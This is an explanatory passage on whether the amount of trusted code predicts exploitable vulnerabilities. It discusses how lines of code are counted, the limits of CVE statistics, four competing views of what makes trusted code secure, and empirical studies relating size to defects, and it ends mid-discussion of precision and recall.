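# Code size as a predictor of exploitable vulnerabilities in security-critical systems

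## What code size, trusted code and exploitability mean

Code size is a common measure of software security. Engineers who build operating systems, cryptographic devices and other likely targets often cite a low number of lines of code as evidence that their design is hard to break. Programmers make mistakes, and more code gives them more chances to make one that an attacker can exploit. A system that depends on less code should therefore have fewer vulnerabilities and be less likely to be compromised. For *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*, Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017) reviewed the proceedings of several leading computer science conferences and found 384 papers that used line counts to argue that a design was secure or that its rivals were not. Only 31 papers offered a mathematical proof. Jain and colleagues disapprove of using line counts this way, although it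 is the norm.

Krook (2026), in *MicroHasTEE*, gives a small example: a PIN-controlled door lock that runs on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer, whose hardware keeps two pieces of software apart. The "Non-secure" half scans the keypad and reports the lock's status. The "Secure" half stores the PIN, counts wrong attempts and controls the current that opens the lock. After three wrong attempts in a row, it rejects every further request, even one with the right PIN. It keeps the count in permanent memory, so cutting the power does not reset it. A thief who takes over the keypad software completely can submit any PIN, but cannot read the stored one or switch on the current directly, and still gets only three tries. A mistake in the keypad code therefore does the owner much less harm than a mistake in the Secure half, so the builder wants the Secure half to be small. Krook gives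 the usual reason, that "more code typically means more bugs".

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security to hold. "Trusted" describes dependence here. A component belongs to the base because its failure would break the system's security, whether or not anyone has good grounds for confidence in it. The official American definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs beneath its operating system.)

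Because the definition refers to a policy, which code belongs to the trusted computing base depends on that policy. The keypad code is outside it if the lock only has to stop a stranger from guessing more than three times, but inside it if the lock has to open only for people whom the owner has told the PIN. In the second case, the keypad code could break the policy by recording the owner's PIN and replaying it later.

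### Defects, vulnerabilities and exploits

A defect is a fault in code that makes it behave differently than intended. A lock that displays two remaining attempts when there is one has a defect, though probably a harmless one. A vulnerability is a defect or design flaw that can break the security policy. When the keypad half requests a PIN check, it passes a memory address to the Secure half, which must confirm that the address lies in Non-secure memory before using it. If a programmer left out that check, an attacker might read or overwrite the Secure half's memory. A vulnerability can also come from the design. If a lock were designed to keep its count of wrong attempts in ordinary memory, unplugging it would reset the count even if the code matched the design exactly.

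A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it in a given deployment, so exploitability depends on the deployment as well as the code. A thief who can only press keys cannot exploit the missing address check, because pressing keys does not let anyone choose a memory address. The vulnerability becomes exploitable once the thief can run software on the Non-secure half, for example through a network connection that the owner added later. An exploited vulnerability is one that someone is known to have used.

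Most defects never lead to a working exploit. Jain and colleagues point out that a bug may not affect anything that matters for security, or may be somewhere an outside attacker cannot trigger it. Even a serious vulnerability may achieve little alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the browser's engineers rate a bug as high severity from its symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already released, and do not generally build an attack to test whether the bug can be exploited. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the code that displays a web page runs in a sandbox, a process with restricted powers, and the attacker needs at least one more bug to escape it.

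*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to the security firm VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The familiar argument that more code means more bugs concerns defects. Extending it to break-ins takes several further steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### How the counting rule changes the figure

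A line of code is one line of program source, usually excluding blanks and comments. Two people can get very different totals for the same program, depending on which lines they include.

MicroHasTEE, Krook's framework for programming both halves of the lock, is a good example because its published line count is broken down by component. The core of the framework is about 400 lines. The project's own code, including hardware drivers and start-up code, comes to 4,548. Krook reports a total of 36,587 for the trusted computing base, because the framework also relies on a compiler for the programming language Haskell (10,137 lines), the runtime system that executes the compiled program (8,644) and the language's base library (13,258). A writer who wanted an impressively small figure could justify counting only the core.

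In the total of 36,587, Krook counts the whole of every library module that the compiler loads, even where MicroHasTEE uses only one definition from it. The compiler discards unused definitions before it generates the program, so Krook expects the real dependency to be much smaller. But the total omits the C compiler, the C library, the linker and the assembler, all of which Krook says the system depends on. The C library alone takes up 72.3 of the 232.7 kibibytes of software in the Secure half, or 31 percent.

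Both compilers belong in the trusted computing base, even though neither runs on the lock, because a faulty compiler can turn correct source into incorrect machine code. Krook counts only one of them. Krook also leaves out the hardware, defining the base as software and assuming that the chip works.

Comparing systems adds more of these choices. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) measures four open-source hypervisors, programs that let several virtual machines share one computer while keeping them apart. Bao and Jailhouse are designed only to divide a machine into fixed parts, while Xen is a general-purpose hypervisor. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating-system core, and needs a separate program called a virtual-machine monitor to manage each virtual machine.

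| Code included in the count | Source lines | Compiled code (KiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Bao | 8,423 | 57.9 |
| Jailhouse, hypervisor alone | 9,929 | 79.3 |
| Jailhouse with its Linux module | 12,109 | 99.4 |
| seL4 kernel alone | 14,758 | 224.7 |
| seL4 kernel with one virtual-machine monitor | 54,981 | 949.0 |
| Xen with most features switched off | 67,342 | 451.5 |

Xen is the largest system in the table by source lines, but seL4 with its monitor is the largest by compiled code, at more than twice Xen's size. seL4's kernel has 1.75 times as many lines as Bao and almost four times as much compiled code. Neither unit is the correct one. Compiled code is what the processor runs, but its size also depends on the compiler's settings, and Martins and Pinto left each hypervisor at its default optimisation level.

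The amount of trusted code also depends on configuration. The Xen figure is for a custom build with almost every optional feature disabled, so an operator who switches features back on trusts more code than the table lists. Xen's own counting tool skips header files, which in C can contain working code as well as declarations. Martins and Pinto changed the tool to include them, which matters because headers make up a third of Bao's total. For the seL4 kernel, they counted a single file that the build process had already merged and expanded, so the table does not apply one counting rule throughout.

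A line count can leave out code that is still part of the system, as the count for Jailhouse does. Martins and Pinto count 12,109 lines, of which 9,929 are in the hypervisor and 2,180 are in a Linux kernel module that provides part of its functionality. But Jailhouse also uses Linux to start the machine, and that copy of Linux keeps running as a privileged "root cell" that helps manage the other virtual machines. Martins and Pinto consider it arguably part of every virtual machine's trusted computing base, yet the module is the only part of the kernel's millions of lines that they count. The table also has no row for firmware, although all four hypervisors start from it and on Arm processors some of it runs with more privilege than the hypervisor.

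The amount of trusted code also depends on whose security is being assessed. Martins and Pinto define the trusted computing base separately for each virtual machine, as every component with enough privilege to harm that machine if the component fails. Under seL4, each monitor manages one virtual machine and has no power over the others, so its 40,223 lines count only toward that machine's trusted computing base. The trusted code common to all the machines is the 14,758-line kernel.

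### Vulnerability density and the limits of CVE counts

Researchers often compare programs of different sizes by dividing the number of vulnerabilities in each by its code size. Security Practices Evaluation Framework gives the standard form, *Vulnerability Density*, which is the total number of vulnerabilities in a program at a point in time divided by its size in thousands of source lines.

A program of 50,000 lines with 10 known vulnerabilities has a density of 0.2 per thousand lines. A program of 500,000 lines with 50 known vulnerabilities has a density of 0.1. The larger program has half the density but five times as many known vulnerabilities, so a low density does not make a system safe. If the developers of the smaller program delete 25,000 lines that contain none of the 10 vulnerabilities, its density doubles to 0.4, although no new vulnerability has appeared. Density also depends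 on which lines are counted. Dividing by Krook's 36,587 lines instead of the project's own 4,548 would cut any density for MicroHasTEE by a factor of eight.

The vulnerability count is less reliable than the measure of code size, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large program contains. Researchers can count only those that somebody looked for, found and reported, and most studies take their counts from the CVE catalogue.

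Anyone who calculated Firefox's vulnerability density from its public record in 2025 would have been measuring how hard people had looked for bugs. Mozilla shipped between 20 and 30 security fixes a month that year. In April 2026, after its engineers had set AI models to search the code, it shipped 423. Some of the bugs were old, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20, and the browser had not suddenly become many times more dangerous.

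The number of entries also depends on how an organisation files its reports. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 (2026) lists 43 CVEs. Forty describe individual problems, and the other three are collective entries that together cover 316 bugs Mozilla found itself. According to Mozilla, some browser makers assign no CVEs to problems they discover internally. Two browsers with identical flaws and identical search efforts could therefore have very different CVE counts.

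The same problem affects the whole CVE catalogue, which gained 48,150 entries in 2025. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, while another tracker's stood at 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including a growing number of security advisories on GitHub and the clearing of backlogs by organisations that issue CVE numbers. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* traces sharp recent jumps to a handful of those organisations, notably GitHub, while most of the largest issuers grew fairly smoothly. Exploitation has grown more slowly. The Next Web reported that published CVEs rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while known exploited vulnerabilities rose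 by 10 percent.

In *Which is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies*, Massacci and Nguyen warned that a model can fit its database perfectly and still be wrong about the software, because the US National Vulnerability Database omits any vulnerability that never received a CVE number. They also found that most databases do not record when a vulnerability entered the code. In April 2026 NIST, which runs the US database, stopped promising to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry, citing the number of entries. Researchers need those product lists to match vulnerabilities to programs.

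### Three questions behind one number

People use the same measure of code size to decide which file to inspect, which of two systems is safer, and whether deleting code from a system would make it safer. Good evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Simple measures such as line counts can help a reviewer with limited time decide where to look. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work by Shin and colleagues on Firefox and the Red Hat Linux kernel, in which line counts, numbers of functions and other simple properties of each file were enough to identify 80 percent of the vulnerable files. A reviewer can use such a ranking without knowing why it works, as long as it beats chance. But the ranking does not show how to improve the code. If a programmer splits a 2,000-line file into two files of 1,000 lines, each will look less risky even though the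 program is as vulnerable as before.

A buyer who has to choose between two systems faces a harder problem. The systems come from different teams and may differ in language, age and the amount of outside scrutiny they have had. Any of these can act as a confounder, a third factor that drives both code size and vulnerability counts and so creates or hides a link between them. Size may also be the wrong thing to compare. Bao has fewer lines than the seL4 kernel alone, yet Martins and Pinto judge the seL4 design "vastly superior" for security, because its virtual machines share only a kernel that has undergone formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code has a stated property. (They add that the proofs do not cover every configuration, and at the time excluded processors with several cores.)

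For a developer thinking of deleting code, most of those differences disappear, since the program keeps the same language, team and history. The effect on security depends on which lines are removed. Removing a network service that attackers can reach also removes any vulnerabilities in it, while removing code that no attacker can reach may only reduce the line count. Removing the door lock's address check, or its limit of three attempts, would make the trusted code smaller but the lock easier to break. Jain and colleagues make the same complaint about using line counts as a target for developers, because the surest way to improve the score is to delete everything.

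## Four views of what makes trusted code secure

Security engineers agree that deleting code makes a system safer in some cases but not in others, and they disagree about what distinguishes those cases. Many treat code size as the best single guide. Others look first at which code an attacker can reach, how well programmers wrote and checked it, or the channels through which it exchanges data with the outside. These views overlap, and some of their best-known advocates hold more than one, but they lead to different advice about where to spend a limited budget.

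### Smaller is safer

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of the size view. It proposes eight design principles for computers that have to protect information, and puts first economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

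Saltzer and Schroeder started from the fact that testers had broken into many general-purpose systems and nobody had a complete method for building one without flaws. Ordinary use does not reveal such flaws, because ordinary users do not try forbidden things. If the programmer of the door lock had left out the check on memory addresses, the lock would still have worked correctly for years, since legitimate keypad software passes only valid addresses. Somebody has to find the mistake by inspecting the code line by line, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought that such inspection could succeed only if the design was small and simple.

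The familiar argument that less code contains fewer mistakes is separate from this argument about review. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) reasons that if programmers make one mistake in every N words of code, a computer with 10,000N words of code has about 10,000 bugs, some of which are presumably security holes. Halving the code halves the bugs if the error rate stays the same, but the rate might also fall. According to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991), size is perhaps the most important influence on how hard software is to produce, and building a big system is a qualitatively different task from building a small one. If harder work leads to more mistakes per line, halving the code would more than halve the bugs.

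Bernstein had tried to follow this advice in qmail, a mail server he began writing in 1995 because he was exasperated by the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. He kept qmail smaller largely by relying on checks the operating system already performed. Sendmail contained a lot of code to check whether a user was allowed to read a mail-forwarding file, and to remember which user had given which instructions. qmail runs a separate delivery program from that user's account, so the operating system applies its usual checks. The computer already depended on those checks, so leaving out the duplicate made the trusted code smaller without adding to it elsewhere.

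An engineer can hold the size view without wanting the whole program to be small, though. In *JVM TCB*, Appel and Wang (2002) studied Java virtual machines, which run programs from strangers while keeping them away from the rest of the computer's memory. A virtual machine checks the incoming program, then uses a compiler to translate it into machine code. A mistake in the compiler can undo the check, so the compiler is trusted code too. Appel and Wang expected more trusted lines to make security problems more likely. In Hotspot, one of Sun's virtual machines, they counted 229,100 lines that had to be right just to keep an incoming program within its own memory.

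Appel and Wang's group at Princeton was designing an alternative in which the compiler's output comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and a short program checks the proof. Faults in the compiler then don't compromise safety, because the checker rejects unsafe output. The design target was 3,600 trusted lines for the same job. To reach it, the group accepted a large increase in untrusted code, with very roughly 200,000 lines of compiler, proof-generating software and other components outside the trusted base. The reduction in trusted code was smaller for the system as a whole, because the libraries that open files and network connections would still need to be trusted. Appel and Wang thought a total of 65,000 trusted lines was plausible with those libraries included.

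Fewer mistakes and easier review reinforce each other, since engineers can use more demanding methods when they have less code. In *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*, Lie (2005) proposed moving the security-critical part of an application into its own virtual machine with a minimal operating system, which would cut the trusted code from millions of lines to tens of thousands. Auditors could then read it and developers could harden it more easily, or developers could rewrite it in a safer language. Lie added that many analysis tools need exponentially more effort as code grows. If nobody does the auditing, hardening or rewriting, a small program's only advantage is that it has fewer places for a mistake.

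### Artificial intelligence and the cost of excess code

In 2026, security engineer Dino Dai Zovi made a new argument for the size view. He argued that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities, then unnecessary attack surface becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability, and defenders should prioritize reducing both attack surface and trusted computing bases. The multiplier is a supposition, not a measurement. Ryan Hurst quotes and endorses the argument in Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*.

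An unneeded service harms the organisation running it only if somebody finds and uses a flaw in it. When finding one took an expert months, most such flaws stayed hidden, and the organisation could put off removing the service. Hurst thinks AI has changed "the math, not the principles", and that a delay that was tolerable on a five-year horizon is intolerable on a six-month one. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) argues that attackers can now find more bugs by spending more on AI, but the organisations that have to install the fixes have not sped up to match. Removing a service, unlike patching it, protects its owner from flaws that nobody has found yet.

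Hurst adds that the code must be "smaller and provable". "Provable" here means that outsiders can check which program is running, and has little to do with formal verification. If an attacker replaces a tiny, well-audited signing service with an equally tiny lookalike, the attacker can do everything the original could, and the audit is worthless. Hurst's remedy combines attestation, in which hardware signs a statement identifying the code it has loaded, with public logs that an operator cannot rewrite unnoticed. In a certificate-issuing service that Hurst is building, the hardware produces a new attestation for every certificate, because a start-up check only covers the machine's state at start-up. Even then, Hurst does not expect attestation to defeat a cloud company with physical access to its own servers, and would keep long-lived keys on hardware that the company does not own.

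### What an attacker can reach

In *Attack Surface* (2004), Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, started from the premise that "code fails". He warned developers that even perfect code is perfect only by the standards of the day. For example, almost nobody in 2000 had heard of integer overflow attacks, which exploit numbers too large for a program to store. Since any code may turn out to contain a vulnerability, only a computer that runs no code is completely safe. As a compromise, Howard recommended running less code by default, letting fewer strangers reach the code that does run, and giving that code fewer privileges in case someone breaks in.

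A flaw that Microsoft fixed that year in PCT, an old encryption protocol that few people still used, shows the appeal of this view. Windows 2000 web servers that used encryption had PCT switched on, so the fix was critical for them. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, but Microsoft had switched PCT off by default, so default installations were unaffected. Switching PCT off protected those servers as well as deleting it would have, as long as no administrator turned it back on.

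Exposure also depends on who the attacker is. Howard describes a program with two network entry points, one open to anybody and the other only to administrators. An attacker will target the first, because anybody who can use the second already has an administrator's powers. Howard, Pincus and Wing turned this idea into a metric in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They compare versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs or vulnerability reports. Howard's example tally includes open network ports, services that run by default and newly installed user accounts, all of which could stay the same if a developer doubled the length of the program.

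Size still matters in this view, because one of Howard's aims is to reduce the amount of code that untrusted users can reach. However, it is hard to know which code they can reach. Students in Bernstein's 2004 course on security holes had to find new ones as homework, and Bernstein disclosed 44. Most were in programs that people wrongly regard as outside the trusted base. One was in a library for playing films. No attacker could connect to it over the network, but a user who downloaded and played a malicious film gave the attacker access to all of that user's files.

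AI may also weaken the barriers that keep code out of reach. In March, LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and free software, quoted a commentator who thought that sandboxing and smaller attack surfaces had only delayed attackers. In the commentator's view, an AI agent faces the same problem again at each layer of sandbox, kernel and hypervisor. If that is right, engineers should treat code behind the first barrier as one step further away, not as unreachable.

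### How well programmers made the code

Bernstein treats the number of bugs as the amount of code multiplied by the rate of mistakes. People who hold the quality view think this rate differs so much between programs that the amount of code is a poor predictor of the number of bugs. Appel and Wang partly agree. They call their own line counts "a very crude measure" because a count indicates little about the quality of the code.

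The history of qmail supports the quality view at least as well as the size view. Version 1.03 had 124,540 words of code in 1998, and the Sendmail release of the same year had 232,188, less than twice as many. Yet Bernstein knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases of qmail, while the release notes for Sendmail versions of that period reported hundreds. Size alone cannot easily explain such a gap. Nor can a small trusted base, since Bernstein admits to having put none of qmail in a sandbox. A bug anywhere in it could have been a security hole, and it survived by having very few bugs. Bernstein attributes this partly to low volume and partly to habits that prevent mistakes, such as splitting the program into processes that cannot alter each other's variables. (The comparison does come from the author of one of the two programs, and Sendmail had far more users to report its bugs.)

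The programming language also matters, because a program in a memory-safe language cannot read or write memory that does not belong to it. This rules out a large class of vulnerabilities, however long the program is. Other flaws remain, so in an interview with SiliconANGLE (2026), David Weston of Microsoft also recommended formal verification for the most critical boundaries in the code. He said that AI agents doing this verification had found a potentially catastrophic flaw before release, in code that had already passed every test and the scrutiny of human experts.

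Proof used to be an argument for small code because it took experts years, and only small programs justified the effort. That is changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If proof comes to require little effort, engineers will have one less reason to insist on small code. But these properties were narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but only for particular entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a model of the processor and operating system. A program could meet that standard and still show a confidential file to the wrong person.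 Someone still has to decide what the program should not do and state it precisely, which is easier for a simple design.

Age and testing are less reliable signs of quality than they once seemed. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*, quotes an account of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finding serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in some of the most heavily tested open-source projects. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs, had been running against these projects for years. Long testing shows that code withstands the methods its testers used, but the code may still contain many flaws that those methods miss.

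Supporters of the quality view can cite the same advances in reply to Dai Zovi. In *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure*, Clinton (2026), the deputy head of information security at Anthropic, argues that there are "only so many ways for software to be wrong" that help an attacker. He expects AI to make it unacceptable to release software with vulnerabilities. Another passage that LWN quoted, in April 2026, explains the mechanism. Attackers gain when people can find bugs that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expert labour on finding just one. Once machines can find every bug that people can, defenders can find them all cheaply too.

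On this argument, excess code is a serious liability only until its developers have cleaned it up. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* cautions that AI helps defenders only if they can process the findings and ship the fixes. A company running an old product that nobody maintains would learn of more vulnerabilities without fixing any. For that company, Dai Zovi's advice to remove the product still looks right.

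### What the code can pass to the outside

The most direct challenge to the size view comes from work on trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operating system. A hospital might use one to process patient records on a rented server without trusting the server's owner. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected only part of an application and were promoted partly for their small amount of trusted code. Ghosn and Kogias, in *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB* (2025), wonder whether security was the real motive for keeping that code small. The first version of SGX had only 94 MB of protected memory, so larger programs ran slowly. Customers now prefer confidential virtual machines, which put a whole operating system, usually Linux, inside the protected area.

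Ghosn and Kogias call pursuing a small trusted base in this setting "a wild goose chase". The data's owner wants to prevent leaks, and small code helps only if someone verifies or audits it. In their review of recent research, Ghosn and Kogias found no work that verified all the code inside such an environment. Auditing is also difficult, because even a small core relies on libraries that rely on further libraries. The hardware already protects what is inside, so an attack has to come through an interaction with untrusted code, such as a system call or an interrupt. Small systems need those interfaces too, and Ghosn and Kogias cite attacks that used malicious interrupts and similar signals against small enclaves as well as full virtual machines.

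Ghosn and Kogias would therefore have developers guarantee what code cannot do, instead of trying to understand everything it does. For example, a program that runs an AI model may depend on a large mathematics library. If the library cannot interact with the rest of the system, they see no security risk in it, whatever its size.

They sketch two ways to build such a system out of isolated modules. In a hierarchical design, a privileged component handles all communication among the modules and with the outside, and lets through only what each module needs. Some existing hardware, including AMD's SEV-SNP, can support this. A decentralised design has no such component. Instead, one trusted module handles the network, another handles storage, and the hardware lets each untrusted module communicate only with the ones it needs. A module that reads files but doesn't need the network would have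 a channel only to the storage module. In an extreme case, a whole server could sit behind a trusted network card that encrypts and filters everything the server sends. Either design needs attestation that covers the boundaries and channels, so that an outsider can check them.

The go-between is itself a trusted computing base, and Ghosn and Kogias concede that the hierarchical design depends on the correctness of "a single small privileged piece of code". The decentralised design divides that responsibility among the network module, the storage module and whatever enforces the channels, but a mistake in any of them could still leak data. Ghosn and Kogias offer a way to move most code out of the trusted base, much as Appel and Wang's group did by checking the compiler's output. They mainly disagree with people who count every line inside the protected area as trusted.

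Bernstein had made a similar proposal in 2007 and also saw where it could fail. In 2003 a researcher found a bug in the part of Sendmail that extracts an address from an email. An attacker could use it to take over the server by sending a message. Bernstein imagines restricting the same code so that it can read only that message and output only one address. An attacker who seized control of the code could then make it output a false address, but could have done that anyway by writing a false address in the message, so the bug would no longer be a vulnerability.

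Restrictions do not always work so well. Researchers had confined the Netscape browser's helper program for looking up websites' network addresses so that it could not touch the user's disk. An attacker who took over the helper could still return false addresses and steal the user's web connections, because the helper had to be able to return addresses to do its job. A similar problem could arise in Ghosn and Kogias's example if the program running the AI model served two customers at once. A bug could put one customer's text into the other's reply, and a go-between that checked only where each reply was going would let it pass. The owner would then have to trust the large program to keep the customers' data separate, so its size and quality would matter again.

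### Where the views make different predictions

Vulnerability records and the history of attacks can test these views, because they lead to different expectations on several points of fact.

| Question | Size view | Exposure view | Quality view | Interface view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do larger programs have more vulnerabilities? | Yes, at least in proportion to size | Yes, but many of the extra ones are out of reach | Only loosely, because rates of mistakes vary so much | Probably, but most of the extra ones cannot leak data if the channels are tight |
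| What best predicts which of two systems is safer? | The amount of trusted code | The amount of code open to untrusted users | Language, testing and proof | The number and design of the channels to untrusted code |
| Does removing unreachable code help? | Yes, since it leaves less to review and less to go wrong if conditions change | Hardly at all | Only if it frees time to improve the rest | No |
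| Where do successful attacks begin? | Anywhere in the trusted code, roughly in proportion to its volume | In features open to strangers by default | In unsafe or poorly checked code | Where protected code meets untrusted code |
| Do attackers break small trusted systems less often? | Yes | Only if those systems also have fewer entry points | Only if their builders checked them better | Not if they have the same interfaces as large ones |
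| Does AI make small code more valuable? | Yes, lastingly | Yes, for code within reach | Yes, until developers have fixed what AI finds | Mainly for the code that controls the channels |

Some findings could fit more than one view, because the people who build small systems may also test them with unusual care and give them few entry points. qmail was both shorter than Sendmail and more carefully written, so its record cannot show which mattered more. Systems in which these properties don't occur together are more informative, such as a small enclave with a complicated interface or a large program in a memory-safe language.

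## Do larger programs contain more vulnerabilities?

Larger programs have more known vulnerabilities on average, and within a program, longer files tend to have more than shorter ones. Supporters of all four views could accept that. They disagree about how closely vulnerabilities follow the amount of code, and on that question the evidence for the size view is weaker. The link appears in nearly every study, but it is usually too weak for a reviewer to pick out unsafe files by size, or for a buyer to pick out unsafe programs. The effect of size is easiest to see in research on ordinary defects, which began much earlier and had far more cases to count.

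### Size and ordinary defects

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, sorted the defects in two releases of an Ericsson telephone-switching system by module, meaning a separately written part of the program. About 60 percent of the defects that testers found before release were in a fifth of the modules. Module size was at best a weak predictor of which modules those were, and the study found no evidence that defect density depended on module size. The modules with the most defects before release were also among those with the fewest afterwards. This makes it harder to infer security from test results, because most entries in the CVE catalogue describe flaws that people found after release.

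Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) got more out of size in *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems*. They followed two large business systems at AT&T through 17 and 9 releases, and used each file's length, age and history to predict how many defects it would have in the next release. The 20 percent of files with the highest predictions contained 83 percent of the defects on average. A much simpler model that used only line counts did nearly as well, with about 73 percent. (The longest fifth of the files also contains far more than a fifth of the code, so this ranking saves a reviewer less reading than it seems to.)

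Line counts have remained hard to beat as predictors of defects. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 72 defect-prediction studies in which ranking modules by size alone matched or beat most sophisticated models.

Many of the alternatives to code size as a predictor mostly track size. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Every "if" adds a path, and long functions contain more "if"s than short ones. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2001), El Emam and colleagues tested a standard set of design measures on the classes of a C++ telecommunications framework, where a class is a bundle of data and the code that works on it. At first the measures seemed to predict which classes had defects. But when they held size fixed,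 which amounts to comparing only classes of similar length, most of the measures lost their link with defects, as Xu and colleagues recount. Size was a confounder, since longer classes had both higher scores and more defects.

Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of check on 118 components of applications built around AI language models, using signs of maintenance work, such as bug fixes, as the outcome. Once they held size fixed, only 10 of their 52 candidate measures still had a significant link to that work. The correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell to 0.06, which is close to zero. Much of the evidence for the common engineering claim that complexity is the enemy of security may therefore be evidence about length. These results do not prove that length itself causes defects, because El Emam and colleagues did not remove the influence of other factors, such as the difficulty of the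 task, from size.

### How fast defects grow with size

A power law is a convenient way to describe the link between size and defects:

V = aS^b

Here V is the number of vulnerabilities (or defects), S is the number of lines of code, a is a constant scale factor, and b determines how fast V grows with S. The density, V/S, is therefore aS^(b−1). The table shows how V and the density change when a program doubles in length.

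| Value of b | Vulnerabilities multiply by | Density multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 1.15 |

When b is 1, every thousand lines of code carries the same expected number of vulnerabilities, whatever the program's size. Bernstein assumes this when he estimates one mistake in every N words of code. When b is between 0 and 1, a longer program still has more vulnerabilities, but fewer per line. When b is above 1, each added line adds more expected vulnerabilities than the one before, which would make sense if large systems are qualitatively harder work, as the National Academies held. The size view holds only if b is clearly above 0, and it is strongest if b is 1 or more.

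Researchers have often plotted defect density against size, which can show a pattern even when size and the number of defects are unrelated. If a 100-line module and a 1,000-line module each have one defect, their densities are 10 and 1 per thousand lines. Anyone who looked only at densities would conclude that the longer module was ten times better, and might advise programmers to write longer modules. But density falls here only because it is the number of defects divided by size, so size affects both axes. Plotting the number of defects against size is safer. If both axes are logarithmic, the slope of the line is b.

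In *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship for Software Modules*, Koru and colleagues (2009) modelled how the risk of a defect changes with class size, instead of relying on defect density. In all four programs they studied, including the Mozilla browser and the programming tool Eclipse, longer classes were more likely to have defects, but the risk rose more slowly than the length. They advised reviewers with a limited budget to start with the small classes, where an hour of reading would reveal more defects.

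Defects could grow in proportion to the size of a whole program (b = 1) even if b is 0.8 for each class, so this does not show that large programs are relatively safe. Programs mostly grow by gaining more classes, and a program with twice as many classes of the usual length should have twice as many defects. If b is 0.8 for classes, ten classes of 100 lines have about 58 percent more defects in total than one class of 1,000 lines. Merging the ten small classes would not remove the extra defects, because the formula compares classes that programmers wrote at different lengths for different purposes.

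### From defects to vulnerabilities

These findings apply to security only if vulnerabilities occur in the same places as other defects, and on the whole they do not. In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan traced 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, to the files that developers changed to fix them. For five releases about a year apart, they checked whether files with many bug reports in the year before the release had vulnerabilities in the year after it. Such files were somewhat more likely to have vulnerabilities, but there were many exceptions. In each release, none of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line was among the 20 with the most bugs per line.

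The numbers of lines of code, new features and past security bugs were generally more closely associated with later vulnerabilities than the numbers of crashes, compatibility problems or other ordinary bugs. But a model based on line counts alone accounted for only 3 to 8 percent of the variation in which files turned out to be vulnerable.

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, found a similar pattern in Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. The US National Vulnerability Database listed 66 vulnerabilities for Vista as of April 2009. The researchers, two of them at Microsoft, counted the vulnerabilities affecting each binary (one of the compiled files that make up the system). They compared those counts with dozens of measures, including size, how often engineers had edited the code, how much of it the tests exercised and how many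 of its engineers had since left the company.

Zimmermann and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the longest binary has the most vulnerabilities, the second longest has the second most, and so on, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Total lines of code had a correlation of 0.281, second only to the number of edits at 0.292. If size and vulnerabilities were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. It is still weak, as they acknowledge, so size was a poor guide to which Vista binaries had the most vulnerabilities.

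### Why a real correlation can predict badly

A significant correlation shows that a link probably exists, but a reviewer wants to know how much work a model based on it would save. Precision and recall measure this. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of vulnerable items that it flags. A reviewer can always trade one for the other, since a model that flags every file has perfect recall but very low precision.

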